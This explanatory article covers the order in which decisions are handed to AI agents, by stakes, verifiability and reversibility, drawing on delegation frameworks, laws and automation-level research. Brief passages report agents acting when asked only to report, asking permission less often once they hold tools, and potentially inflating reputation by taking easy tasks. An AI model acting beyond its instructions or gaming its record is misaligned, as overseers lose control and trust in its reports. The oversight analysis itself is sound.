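# Which decisions to hand to AI first: ordering by stakes, verifiability and reversibility

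## What does it mean to order decisions by stakes, verifiability and reversibility?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that acts through other software, for example by sending messages, editing files, running code or spending money. Anyone who uses one has to choose which decisions it may make alone. A widely shared answer is to start with decisions that do little harm if wrong, are easy to check and can be undone. Decisions that would do great harm if wrong, take years to judge or can't be undone come later, if at all, once experience with the easier ones justifies handing them over. This sequence is the graduated order, and its three criteria are stakes, verifiability and reversibility.

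Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for everyday purchases in *Who Are We Recommending To?*. They argue that delegation works best when users can spell out what they want, the outcome is easy to verify and little is at stake. Reordering the usual printer paper meets these conditions, unlike planning a honeymoon.

### Delegating a decision

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving it the authority to settle that decision. Asking it for advice or a draft is not delegation, even when it does nearly all the work. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund. A manager who asks a chatbot whether the claim looks sound, reads the answer and then pays has taken advice. A manager who has the chatbot write the reply and then signs it has used a draft. The manager has delegated the decision only if the refund goes out without anyone at the shop approving it.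 Engineers who study automation have graded the many cases in between, and one well-known scale has ten levels.

Companies can hand work to AI much faster than they hand over the authority to make decisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide research inside an AI company into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding. They note that Anthropic reports its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges, and they estimate from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. Deciding has shifted to AI the least. Chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still give the go-ahead on matters such as releasing a model. People can keep formal authority without exercising much of it, though, and Pistillo and colleagues warn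 that reviewers who face more output than they can read may start to rubber-stamp it. If a manager approves every refund the chatbot proposes without reading it, the chatbot is in effect making the decision.

Ordinary language often leaves it unclear whether a speaker wants advice or action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which a model must act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 12 pairs of scenarios, only the request differs. In one pair, the calendar edit is the same, but one instruction is to move a meeting to 3 PM and the other is to look for conflicts and report back. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, the rate at which models acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%,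 and in 8 of the 12 pairs the majority would still have let the agent go ahead. Three students are a small sample, but their votes suggest that people can easily mistake a request for a report for permission to act.

One remedy is to write the limits down beforehand. Institutions already approve rules and let staff act under them without approving each act, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out, and the same construct can serve for agents. The rules mark out an envelope of permitted actions. Inside it the agent acts; at its edge the agent asks; outside it the agent passes the matter up or abstains. Because an agent must often infer from text whether an action falls inside, the paper adds a version with probabilities. The agent may take an action *a* only if

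P(*a* meets every condition) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) scores how severe the action is and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. By way of illustration, a shop might require 95% confidence before a small refund and 99.9% before a large one. That is the stakes part of the graduated order in one line. Verifiability and reversibility do not appear in the formula, although without some means of checking past decisions nobody could tell whether the agent's 95% deserves belief.

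Explicit rules seem to help. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy fixed the right answer, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind of case) ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Without such a policy, all ten models he tested stopped to ask less often when they had the tools themselves than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent's own account of when it would ask is therefore poor evidence of when it will stop and ask while doing the work.

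Whoever hands a decision to AI remains answerable for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. This works tolerably well between people because an employee can lose her job or pay damages, but an AI agent can do neither. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without some equivalent arrangement for AI, responsibility spreads out until nobody can say who is to blame. In practice, this suggests that when a shop lets an agent issue refunds, the agent has the authority but the shop answers to the customer for how the agent uses it.

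*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and agents, adds that the delegation should itself be revocable. The team keeps a registry of what it has handed over and why, and can give any item back to a person without stigma. Revoking a delegation doesn't undo its results. A shop can switch off its refund agent immediately, but customers keep the money it has already paid out.

### The three criteria

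The stakes of a decision are the loss that follows if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. That loss may be money, injury, legal liability or wasted years. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "criticality" for much the same thing. The definition assumes that nobody corrects the mistake so that stakes stay separate from verifiability and reversibility. Otherwise, a grave error that someone catches and repairs within the hour would count as low-stakes.

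Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether a decision was right. A check may take a scarce expert a week, have to wait years for evidence, or be quick and easy but pass wrong answers. Verifiability can therefore be measured by the resources a check uses, the delay before feedback and the check's error rate. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the checkable end and open-ended research at the other. Matters of taste are also hard to check. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that an agent can confirm that a battery has the right voltage but not that a novel will move its reader.

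Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo the effects of a decision. Very similar actions can differ greatly in reversibility. In Pochampally's example, a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. The user can restore a thumbnail image for 30 days if the agent moves it to the Trash, but not if the agent deletes it permanently. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database.

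None of these properties determines the others. A routine email has low stakes, and its recipient can often see immediately whether it is accurate, but the sender cannot recall it. A proof that a widely used encryption scheme is secure may have very high stakes, yet a proof assistant, a program that tests each step of a formal argument, can still check it. People must still make sure that the formal statement captures the claim they care about. Choosing what to watch tonight has low stakes but is hard to check.

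Abdollahpouri and colleagues treat reversibility as part of stakes, so their table of everyday decisions has no separate column for it and can't set apart a low-stakes action that can't be undone, such as sending a minor email. They rate choosing tonight's film as low in both stakes and verifiability, and recommend little delegation. They rate choosing a family health-insurance plan as high in stakes and middling in verifiability, and recommend medium to high delegation, with the agent and the human sharing the choice. Low stakes alone therefore don't make a decision a good candidate for delegation. The insurance choice is rated more suitable apparently because a family can write down more of what it wants from a plan than from a film.

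The criteria are distinct but hard to separate in real cases. Pochampally built 24 scenario pairs to change only the stakes or only the reversibility of an action, but a later review found that 13 of them also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing those pairs changed the results for some models. Higher stakes had seemed to reduce the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol acted by 41.7 percentage points, but the reduction was 12.0 points on the remaining pairs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the reduction grew to 100 points. With so few pairs, none of these figures is a stable measure of how strongly a model responds to stakes, but they show how much a comparison can mislead when it changes more than one factor.

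### A refund, a code change and a research programme

Three decisions cover most of the range of stakes, verifiability and reversibility. An online shop decides whether to refund $40 to a customer who reports a damaged lamp. A software team decides whether to merge a code change covered by tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare its output with the expected result. A research institute chooses its programme for the next ten years.

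| Decision | Stakes | Verifiability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 customer refund | Low: the sum itself and some goodwill | High: order and return records settle most claims in minutes | Partial: the shop can reclaim the money, awkwardly, or write it off |
| Code change covered by tests | Low to medium, depending on what the software runs | High for behaviour that the tests cover, lower for the rest | High before release; lower once the change has altered data or reached users |
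| Ten-year research programme | High: a decade of money and careers | Low: results take years, and nobody sees what the rejected programme would have found | Low: the institute can stop, but it cannot recover the years |

The refund comes before the research programme in the graduated order because it does better on every criterion. The refund and the code change are harder to rank, because a wrong refund usually does less harm but the team can undo the code change more cleanly. Decision A comes before decision B when A has no higher stakes, is no harder to check and is no harder to undo, and does better on at least one of the three. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank the sent email against the security proof, because the email has lower stakes but the proof is easier for a machine to check. The rule gives clear guidance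 at the two ends of the order and leaves the middle to judgement. Anyone who wants a complete sequence has to add something, such as a weight for each criterion or a veto on anything irreversible.

The criteria apply to single decisions as well as whole projects. An institute could let agents run experiments, search the literature and draft proposals for years without letting them choose the research programme.

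### Why the question is live in 2026

AI agents now act in real systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on use from late 2025 and early 2026, found that the longest uninterrupted turns of the company's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, although the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Some systems that combine several agents already ran for hours without a person. In a sample of nearly a million individual actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. People therefore seemed to be starting with decisions that were easier to hand over. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

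The tasks have since grown. According to OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers pick the tasks that suit agents, the success rate reflects their judgement about delegation as well as the agents' skill.

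Observers disagree about how capable AI is beyond work that can be checked. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the latest figures from the evaluation nonprofit METR, says the leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the working-week figure is misleading, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work inside OpenAI and Google is messier. On either account, the best evidence of what AI can do comes from the tasks that are easiest to check, so it is unclear how much of its apparent weakness on uncheckable decisions is due to lower ability and how much to the difficulty of scoring them.

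The graduated order raises two questions. The first is whether low-stakes, checkable and reversible decisions are the right ones to hand over first, and whether a good record on them justifies handing over the rest. The second is whether people and companies will keep to the order if the most valuable decisions, such as what to study for the next ten years, come last and a rival can gain by handing them over early.

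## Who proposes such an order, and in what form?

In the first half of 2026, several groups published schemes for dividing decisions between people and AI agents. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, a research centre at MIT's business school, a project-management specialist in Barcelona and the government of Singapore. All agree with the graduated order on which decisions belong at its two ends. They differ on decisions that are clear but high-stakes, and on whether an agent can earn more authority. Some schemes only sort decisions as they stand today. Fewer have a rule for when a decision moves to a tier with more autonomy, which an order over time also needs.

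### Splitting work until someone can check each part

The DeepMind framework, by Tomašev and colleagues, is the most detailed. It lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. These include stakes, verifiability and reversibility, along with complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources a task needs, the legal and ethical limits on it, the amount of sensitive background information it requires, and how far success is a matter of taste. The framework gives no formula for combining the eleven. It excludes only options that another option beats outright, so it doesn't settle the middle of the order.

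Under the central rule, "contract-first decomposition", a delegator may hand over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part fits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Verifiability then depends partly on how the delegator divides the work, because a task that nobody can check as a whole may contain many parts that are easy to check.

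Suppose a software team wants an agent to speed up an online shop's checkout page. "Faster, without breaking anything" is too vague to check, so the team splits the task. One part is to rewrite a slow database query so that it returns the same rows as before, which a test can check by comparing the old and new results. Another is to bring the page's response time under a fifth of a second on a fixed set of recorded visits, which a program can time. The agent could save more time by showing stock levels that are up to a minute old, but no test can settle whether customers should put up with that. Splitting the task further doesn't help, because the answer depends on what the shop wants. The framework reserves some parts of a task for people, and the team would keep this decision.

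Stakes and reversibility then determine what the agent may do with its parts. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can hold a standing permission, so it may edit a separate copy of the code whenever it needs to. In high-stakes settings, such as the team's release to the live shop, it gets access only for the duration of a task that requires it, if necessary after a person approves. Reversibility also determines the response to failure. If the new query fails its test, the system can pass that part to another agent automatically. If an agent fails halfway through an irreversible change to customers' stored orders, it must stop or call a person.

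Irreversible acts need a further safeguard when agents pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Accepting liability would mean little unless some company were answerable for the agent.

Negotiating the terms, writing them down and checking the result takes time and money. The framework therefore has a "complexity floor", below which tasks with low stakes, little uncertainty and a short duration can skip the procedure. For example, the procedure isn't worthwhile if a team needs twenty minutes to specify and check a one-minute correction to a misspelled label. Tomašev and colleagues don't say where the floor lies, and it will drop wherever automated tests make checking easier.

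The code change also shows a weakness in splitting tasks, since every part can pass its test while the whole is wrong. *HAIF*, the framework for mixed teams of people and AI, gives an invented example in which a reviewer finds that AI-written code handles authentication correctly and passes its tests, but applies a business rule that contradicts the specification. How to split a task is also a decision, and it can be harder to check than any of the parts. A research institute could check every experiment in a ten-year programme, but no way of dividing the programme would test whether the institute should have studied something else. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some errors surface long after a task counts as complete, and propose lowering the agent's reputation retroactively when that happens. They support their framework with management theory and existing software protocols but no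 trial, so it is hard to tell how much real work splits as cleanly as a database query.

### Sorting decisions inside companies

Few managers will weigh eleven characteristics for each decision. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the university's Center for Information Systems Research, needs only ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is what follows from a wrong decision, and it includes how hard the decision is to reverse. Together they give four types:

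- Routine decisions are clear and low in risk. The company automates them, and a person watches for patterns.
- Consequential decisions are clear but high in risk. AI may act within guardrails, while people set the tolerance for error and handle exceptions.
- Exploratory decisions are ambiguous but low in risk. People and AI work them out together.
- Strategic decisions are ambiguous and high in risk. AI supplies analysis, and executives lead.

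Ambiguity and verifiability are related but different. A team can write a program in many acceptable ways, so the data don't determine the answer, yet a test can check each version in seconds. A forecast of next year's electricity demand has one right answer, but nobody can check it until that year is over. A manager who sorts by ambiguity would hand the forecast to AI and hold back the program, while one who sorts by verifiability would do the opposite.

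The matrix also allows an exception to the graduated order. At One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that supplies most of the briefing's examples, agents may upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets, although MIT CISR classes this as high-risk. The company reasoned that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. One of its limits is that an agent must never get a customer's price wrong. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app, but that figure doesn't show how often the answers were wrong or how many of them changed a customer's account.

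*HAIF* is stricter. Its author, Marc Bara, has teams rate each task on how well defined it is, how feasible it is to verify, how bad an error would be, and how well AI has already done on that type of task. A table converts the ratings into one of four tiers:

- In Tier 1, a person does the work with AI's help.
- In Tier 2, AI produces the result, and a person reviews all of it before it goes out.
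- In Tier 3, people check only a sample.
- In Tier 4, AI works alone within set limits, and people audit it from time to time.

A separate label, "AI-restricted", excludes AI altogether. A well-specified code change with good tests and an established record reaches Tier 3 if an error would stay inside the company and be easy to correct, and Tier 2 if it would reach customers. No task rises above Tier 2 if an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, however clear the task is and however good AI's record. Only Tiers 3 and 4 are delegation in the strict sense, so *HAIF* never delegates a high-consequence decision, whereas One NZ does when the decision is clear enough.

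Neither side has much evidence. MIT CISR based its matrix on some thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, who were describing their own firms. One NZ also approved some of the material about itself. Bara calls his thresholds estimates and leaves testing them to future work. Even in his invented example, the team doesn't quite follow the table. The team rates an update to the user manual as medium in verifiability and consequence, and AI's record as only "emerging". The nearest row gives Tier 1, but the team chooses Tier 2, then moves the work down to Tier 1 after the draft needs heavy revision.

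The closest match to all three criteria is government guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in how much damage an error can do. The first version, issued in January, already included reversibility, and the May update added company cases.

In one of these, Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored every type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The AI agent settles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining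 10%, which include security changes and software releases. Dayos reports that the switch saved $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rate. It also classes access requests as fully reversible, although someone given access by mistake may read information they shouldn't see before the company withdraws it.

IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. Read strictly, this would require approval for the $40 refund, although it is one of the easiest decisions to check. Elsewhere, the guidance describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, which would let the refund through. Without such a threshold, the reversibility criterion alone would keep many small decisions with humans that the other criteria would hand to AI.

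### Legal limits on delegation

Legislators mostly sort decisions by stakes, which they measure by the effect on the person concerned. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

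The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including policing, border control, hiring and managing workers, scoring people's credit and deciding on access to education. The Act doesn't forbid companies to automate such decisions, but it requires developers to build the systems so that people can oversee and override them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When the European Commission adds uses to the list or removes them, it must consider, among other factors, how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. The Act doesn't count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

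California adopted a narrower and more demanding rule. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire someone, as his office announced in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The main duties also apply to employers who rely "primarily" on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). From July 2027, a person must corroborate the system's result. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law therefore covers decisions because of their stakes and requires verification before an employer uses the AI's result.

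Accounts of the law differ on what counts as corroboration. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says reviewers must bring their own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* mentions other evidence, such as performance reviews. But National Law Review says a reviewer may also use the information behind the system's output. If a faulty attendance log caused the AI to recommend a dismissal, a manager who rereads the same log will confirm the mistake. To catch rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who rarely overrule an agent or who approve its actions very quickly.

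The California law covers a small part of working life. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments. Other laws in the 2026 package protect particular professions. Clinics and hospitals may not let AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, as PYMNTS reports, and lawyers may not hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI. A brief is only a draft until a lawyer files it, so the rule for lawyers restricts the work itself as well as the authority to decide.

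Unlike the company schemes, these laws don't relax their requirements for an organization with a good record. An employer in California that has corroborated a thousand AI recommendations without finding a mistake must still corroborate the next one. The Commission can take a use off the EU's list if it no longer poses a significant risk, but that changes the rules for everyone.

### What moves a decision up a tier

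The four schemes in the table all allow agents more freedom over time, but only *HAIF* specifies how much experience is enough. Its thresholds are Bara's estimates.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Most autonomy | Least autonomy | What allows more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Eleven characteristics, including all three criteria | Standing permission | Permission for one task, with human approval where needed | A verified record above a threshold that the delegator sets |
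| MIT CISR | Ambiguity and risk | AI acts, and a person monitors patterns | AI analyses, and executives decide | Growing confidence among the staff |
| *HAIF* | Definition, verifiability, consequence of error, AI's record on the task type | AI works alone within limits | No AI | A set number of work cycles with few errors and no critical one |
| Dayos, in IMDA's guidance | Severity, reversibility, feasibility of oversight | Agent resolves the request | Agent does not touch the request | Safeguards that prove themselves in real use |

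The One NZ examples show that confidence can be a loose rule for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Marketing staff review the customer groups that an agent selects before each campaign, and may give it more freedom as they come to trust it. The company also tries new agents on small groups of customers before scaling them up. Its marketing teams first used agents to draft campaign content, which MIT CISR counts as low-risk because people can fix mistakes before they matter. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR counts as high-risk. The content may be the same, but the low rating depended on the human review that the new campaigns remove. A company that rates a decision while people still check it can therefore underestimate the stakes of delegating it.

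Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, staged its rollout of AI coding agents by who could use them and what they could reach. In October 2025 it gave them to its own employees, for less critical systems only and without connections to outside tools. Drawing on experience from that phase, it is now extending them to other agencies, and contractors will follow. These stages mostly widen the agents' reach, and a developer's agent may have no more authority over any single code change than it had at the start.

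Promotion can also be very fast, with a single click giving a type of action standing permission. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command, though the system asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

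Under *HAIF* the same change would take months. A task type needs at least three work cycles in Tier 1 before it can move to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and another eight before Tier 4, which adds up to at least 32 weeks with two-week cycles. Moving down is deliberately quicker. It takes only one critical error or two consecutive cycles above the permitted error rate, and any team member can trigger the change without approval. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for access rights, which the system would cancel along the whole chain of agents if one agent's reputation suddenly fell.

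The two frameworks differ on whether a good record transfers between tasks. In *HAIF* it counts only for the type of task that produced it, and an AI system new to a task starts as "unproven" whatever it has done elsewhere. A good record on code changes can earn an agent more freedom with those, but not with security reviews. Tomašev and colleagues give an agent a reputation that can follow it from task to task. They warn that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk work, so they propose certifying skills separately. With enough separate certificates, their system comes close to *HAIF*'s. If a record doesn't transfer, a team can still start with the easy decisions, but success with those is no particular reason to hand over the hard ones.

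Starting with the easy decisions can also leave people less prepared to judge the rest. Tomašev and colleagues point out that staff who no longer do routine work lose the practice they need for difficult cases, and suggest leaving some routine tasks to people. *HAIF* requires periodic cycles without AI for the same reason. In Bara's invented example, a developer admits to not having written a test from scratch for three months, and the team schedules a cycle in which people write the tests themselves.

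Promotion by track record also depends on quick feedback. A software team learns within days or weeks whether most of its code changes worked. *HAIF* would bar AI from choosing a ten-year research programme, because the choice is hard to verify and a wrong choice would have serious consequences. If an institute ignored this rule and counted each programme as one cycle, the three cycles that *HAIF* requires for the first promotion would take thirty years.

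## What do levels-of-automation models say about high-stakes decisions?

The tiers in *HAIF* and in Singapore's guidance resemble older ones in engineering. Since the 1970s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have graded how much authority a computer can hold and asked how much it should hold. Advisers to American aviation concluded from this work that when a decision is risky and uncertain, the computer may suggest an option but a person should choose. This rule helps only if the person also checks the suggestion.

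### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operator can steer every movement, leave everything to the computer, or choose something in between. The table follows the wording in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and uses the $40 refund as an example.

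| Level | What the computer does | The refund for a damaged lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A clerk reads the complaint and decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists full payment, part payment, a new lamp and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen drops refusal because the photograph shows a crack |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends full payment |
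| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clerk clicks, and the system pays |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system pays after an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The system pays and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The clerk can look up the payment |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The system reports only the payments it classes as unusual |
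| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The system pays, and the clerk has no say |

Delegation begins at level 6, where a payment goes through if nobody answers the request. At level 5, the payment needs someone's approval. A coding agent that asks before it runs a command works at level 5, as does an agent that follows IMDA's advice to seek approval for irreversible actions. The steps between levels are not equal in size, and the National Research Council did not intend the numbers as measurements.

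A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. One shop's system might gather every record about the lamp and leave the judgement to a clerk, while another might pay any claim under $50 without looking anything up. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The ten levels mainly describe selecting a decision.

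A shop can automate all four stages of the refund. Software fetches the order, the delivery record and the customer's photograph, compares them, chooses a full refund and sends the money. For the ten-year research programme, an institute might let AI do most of the work before and after the decision but leave the choice to its directors. AI could collect papers, grant figures and the institute's past results, and estimate what each candidate programme would cost. Once the directors had chosen, software could book equipment and advertise posts.

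The functions are harder to separate than this suggests. The National Research Council counted filtering as part of acquiring information, and a filter may highlight the relevant items or hide the rest. Suppose an AI system reads ten thousand papers for the institute and passes on fifty. If none of the fifty concerns a promising but unfashionable field, the directors won't consider that field, and they would have to search the other papers to find out what they had missed. Automating the first function has then partly determined the outcome of the third. The Council's list of features for information systems includes estimates of how certain each item is and checks of one source against another, which would help a little but wouldn't reveal a missing field.

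### People first, consequences second

The 2000 model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Its main criteria concern the people who still work with the system. *Designing automation for human use*, a companion article by Parasuraman, lists four: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are reliability, the risks attached to a decision's consequences and the ease of connecting the system to others.

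The graduated order is based on how much harm a mistake in each decision would do. Parasuraman and his colleagues started from the operator, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. At the shop, an agent that settles the easy refunds leaves the clerk with the disputed ones, so the clerk's work may become harder even though there are fewer cases. Someone who has lost track of a process is also poorly prepared to step in when it goes wrong. Two decisions with equal stakes can therefore call for different levels of automation if automating one keeps its supervisor well informed and automating the other doesn't.

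### The aviation rule

The National Research Council had already proposed an upper limit for the third function in a 1998 study that Parasuraman and Wickens helped edit. The Council compared two actions an air traffic control computer might take by itself. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences and little risk, but sending an instruction to the cockpit is less predictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The Council concluded that more uncertain tasks should stay at lower levels of automation.

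The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set a specific limit in *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard. Under item 3.11.8, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with "greater uncertainty and risk". Higher levels are acceptable when uncertainty and risk are relatively low. The limit is a recommendation, worded with "should", whereas the FAA uses "shall" for its requirement that automation must not remove the user from command.

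Read literally, the limit rules out even an "approve" button, since a system that executes its own suggestion after a click is at level 5. In practice, this differs little from the lower levels, where, according to the National Research Council, a controller may speak a suggested instruction over the radio or transmit it to the cockpit with a single keystroke. The keystroke is quicker, but speaking the instruction at least makes the controller go through its content.

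The rule places the refund and the research programme as the graduated order does. Refunds are low in risk and fairly predictable, so the shop may choose a high level of automation. Other items in the FAA standard would keep it from choosing the highest, because users must stay in command and should be continuously aware of what the system is doing. Level 7, where the system pays and always reports the payment, fits these items better than level 9 or 10. Choosing a research programme is risky and uncertain, so AI may at most recommend one.

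The rule differs from the graduated order in three ways, however. It sets a ceiling with no procedure for raising it after a good record, although the Council did want designers to introduce new tools gradually and monitor the early experience. It doesn't mention reversibility. And uncertainty, like MIT CISR's ambiguity, is different from verifiability. A controller can't be sure in advance that a pilot will follow an instruction, but can usually see soon afterwards whether the aircraft has turned.

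The rule also doesn't settle what to do about decisions that are risky but clear, such as One NZ's plan upgrades. The Council's conclusion is based on how uncertain a decision is, so it would allow an agent to make the change. The FAA's wording combines uncertainty and risk but doesn't explain what to do when a task has only one of them.

### When the automation fails

The rule reflects a worry that automation makes people worse at stepping in. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) More automation should improve results and reduce workload while it works, but make results worse when it fails.

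Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, ranges from −1, where more automation always went with a lower score, to +1, where it always went with a higher one.

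| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence is strongest for the first result, weaker but still statistically significant for performance after failure, and barely significant for situation awareness. Because the method uses ranks, it measures how consistently performance fell, not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could reflect a slightly slower response or a disaster.

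The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also helped to select or carry out actions. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and normal performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. A likely explanation for the pattern is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better picture of the situation, which they can use when the automation stops.

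If the boundary is real, it lies below the FAA's ceiling, because a computer that suggests one option is already helping to select the action. A designer worried mainly about sudden failures would then have reason to limit automation to analysis for the riskiest decisions and let people use that analysis to make their own choice.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms in simulators, doubt that the result applies to skilled work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Of those four, one found better routine performance with more automation, one found worse and two found no difference. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. They accept that the findings may help designers of simple systems, but they see little support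 for extending them to complex workplaces and suspect that the concept of levels is itself at fault.

Some practitioners had reached a similar view. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 FAA report on airlines that had begun with rigid definitions of automation levels. Pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, so no single scale of levels described what they did. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

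Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators tested the pressure-relief system with either no computer guidance or one of three increasing levels of it. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and their situation awareness was better on the researchers' own measure.

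In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the computer that guided the operators kept working, so it is unsurprising that the computer's help didn't hinder them. Wickens and colleagues also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The study didn't measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that higher automation left them more detached from the task.

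The first objection is the most damaging, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistance fails. It removes the strongest counterexample but doesn't show the effect in a realistic setting, and Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect extends to real workplaces is an open question. The laboratory result is still a reason for caution about high-stakes decisions, where a rare failure can outweigh many small savings, but a hospital or a shop can't use it to estimate how large the penalty would be.

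### Machine authority and human control

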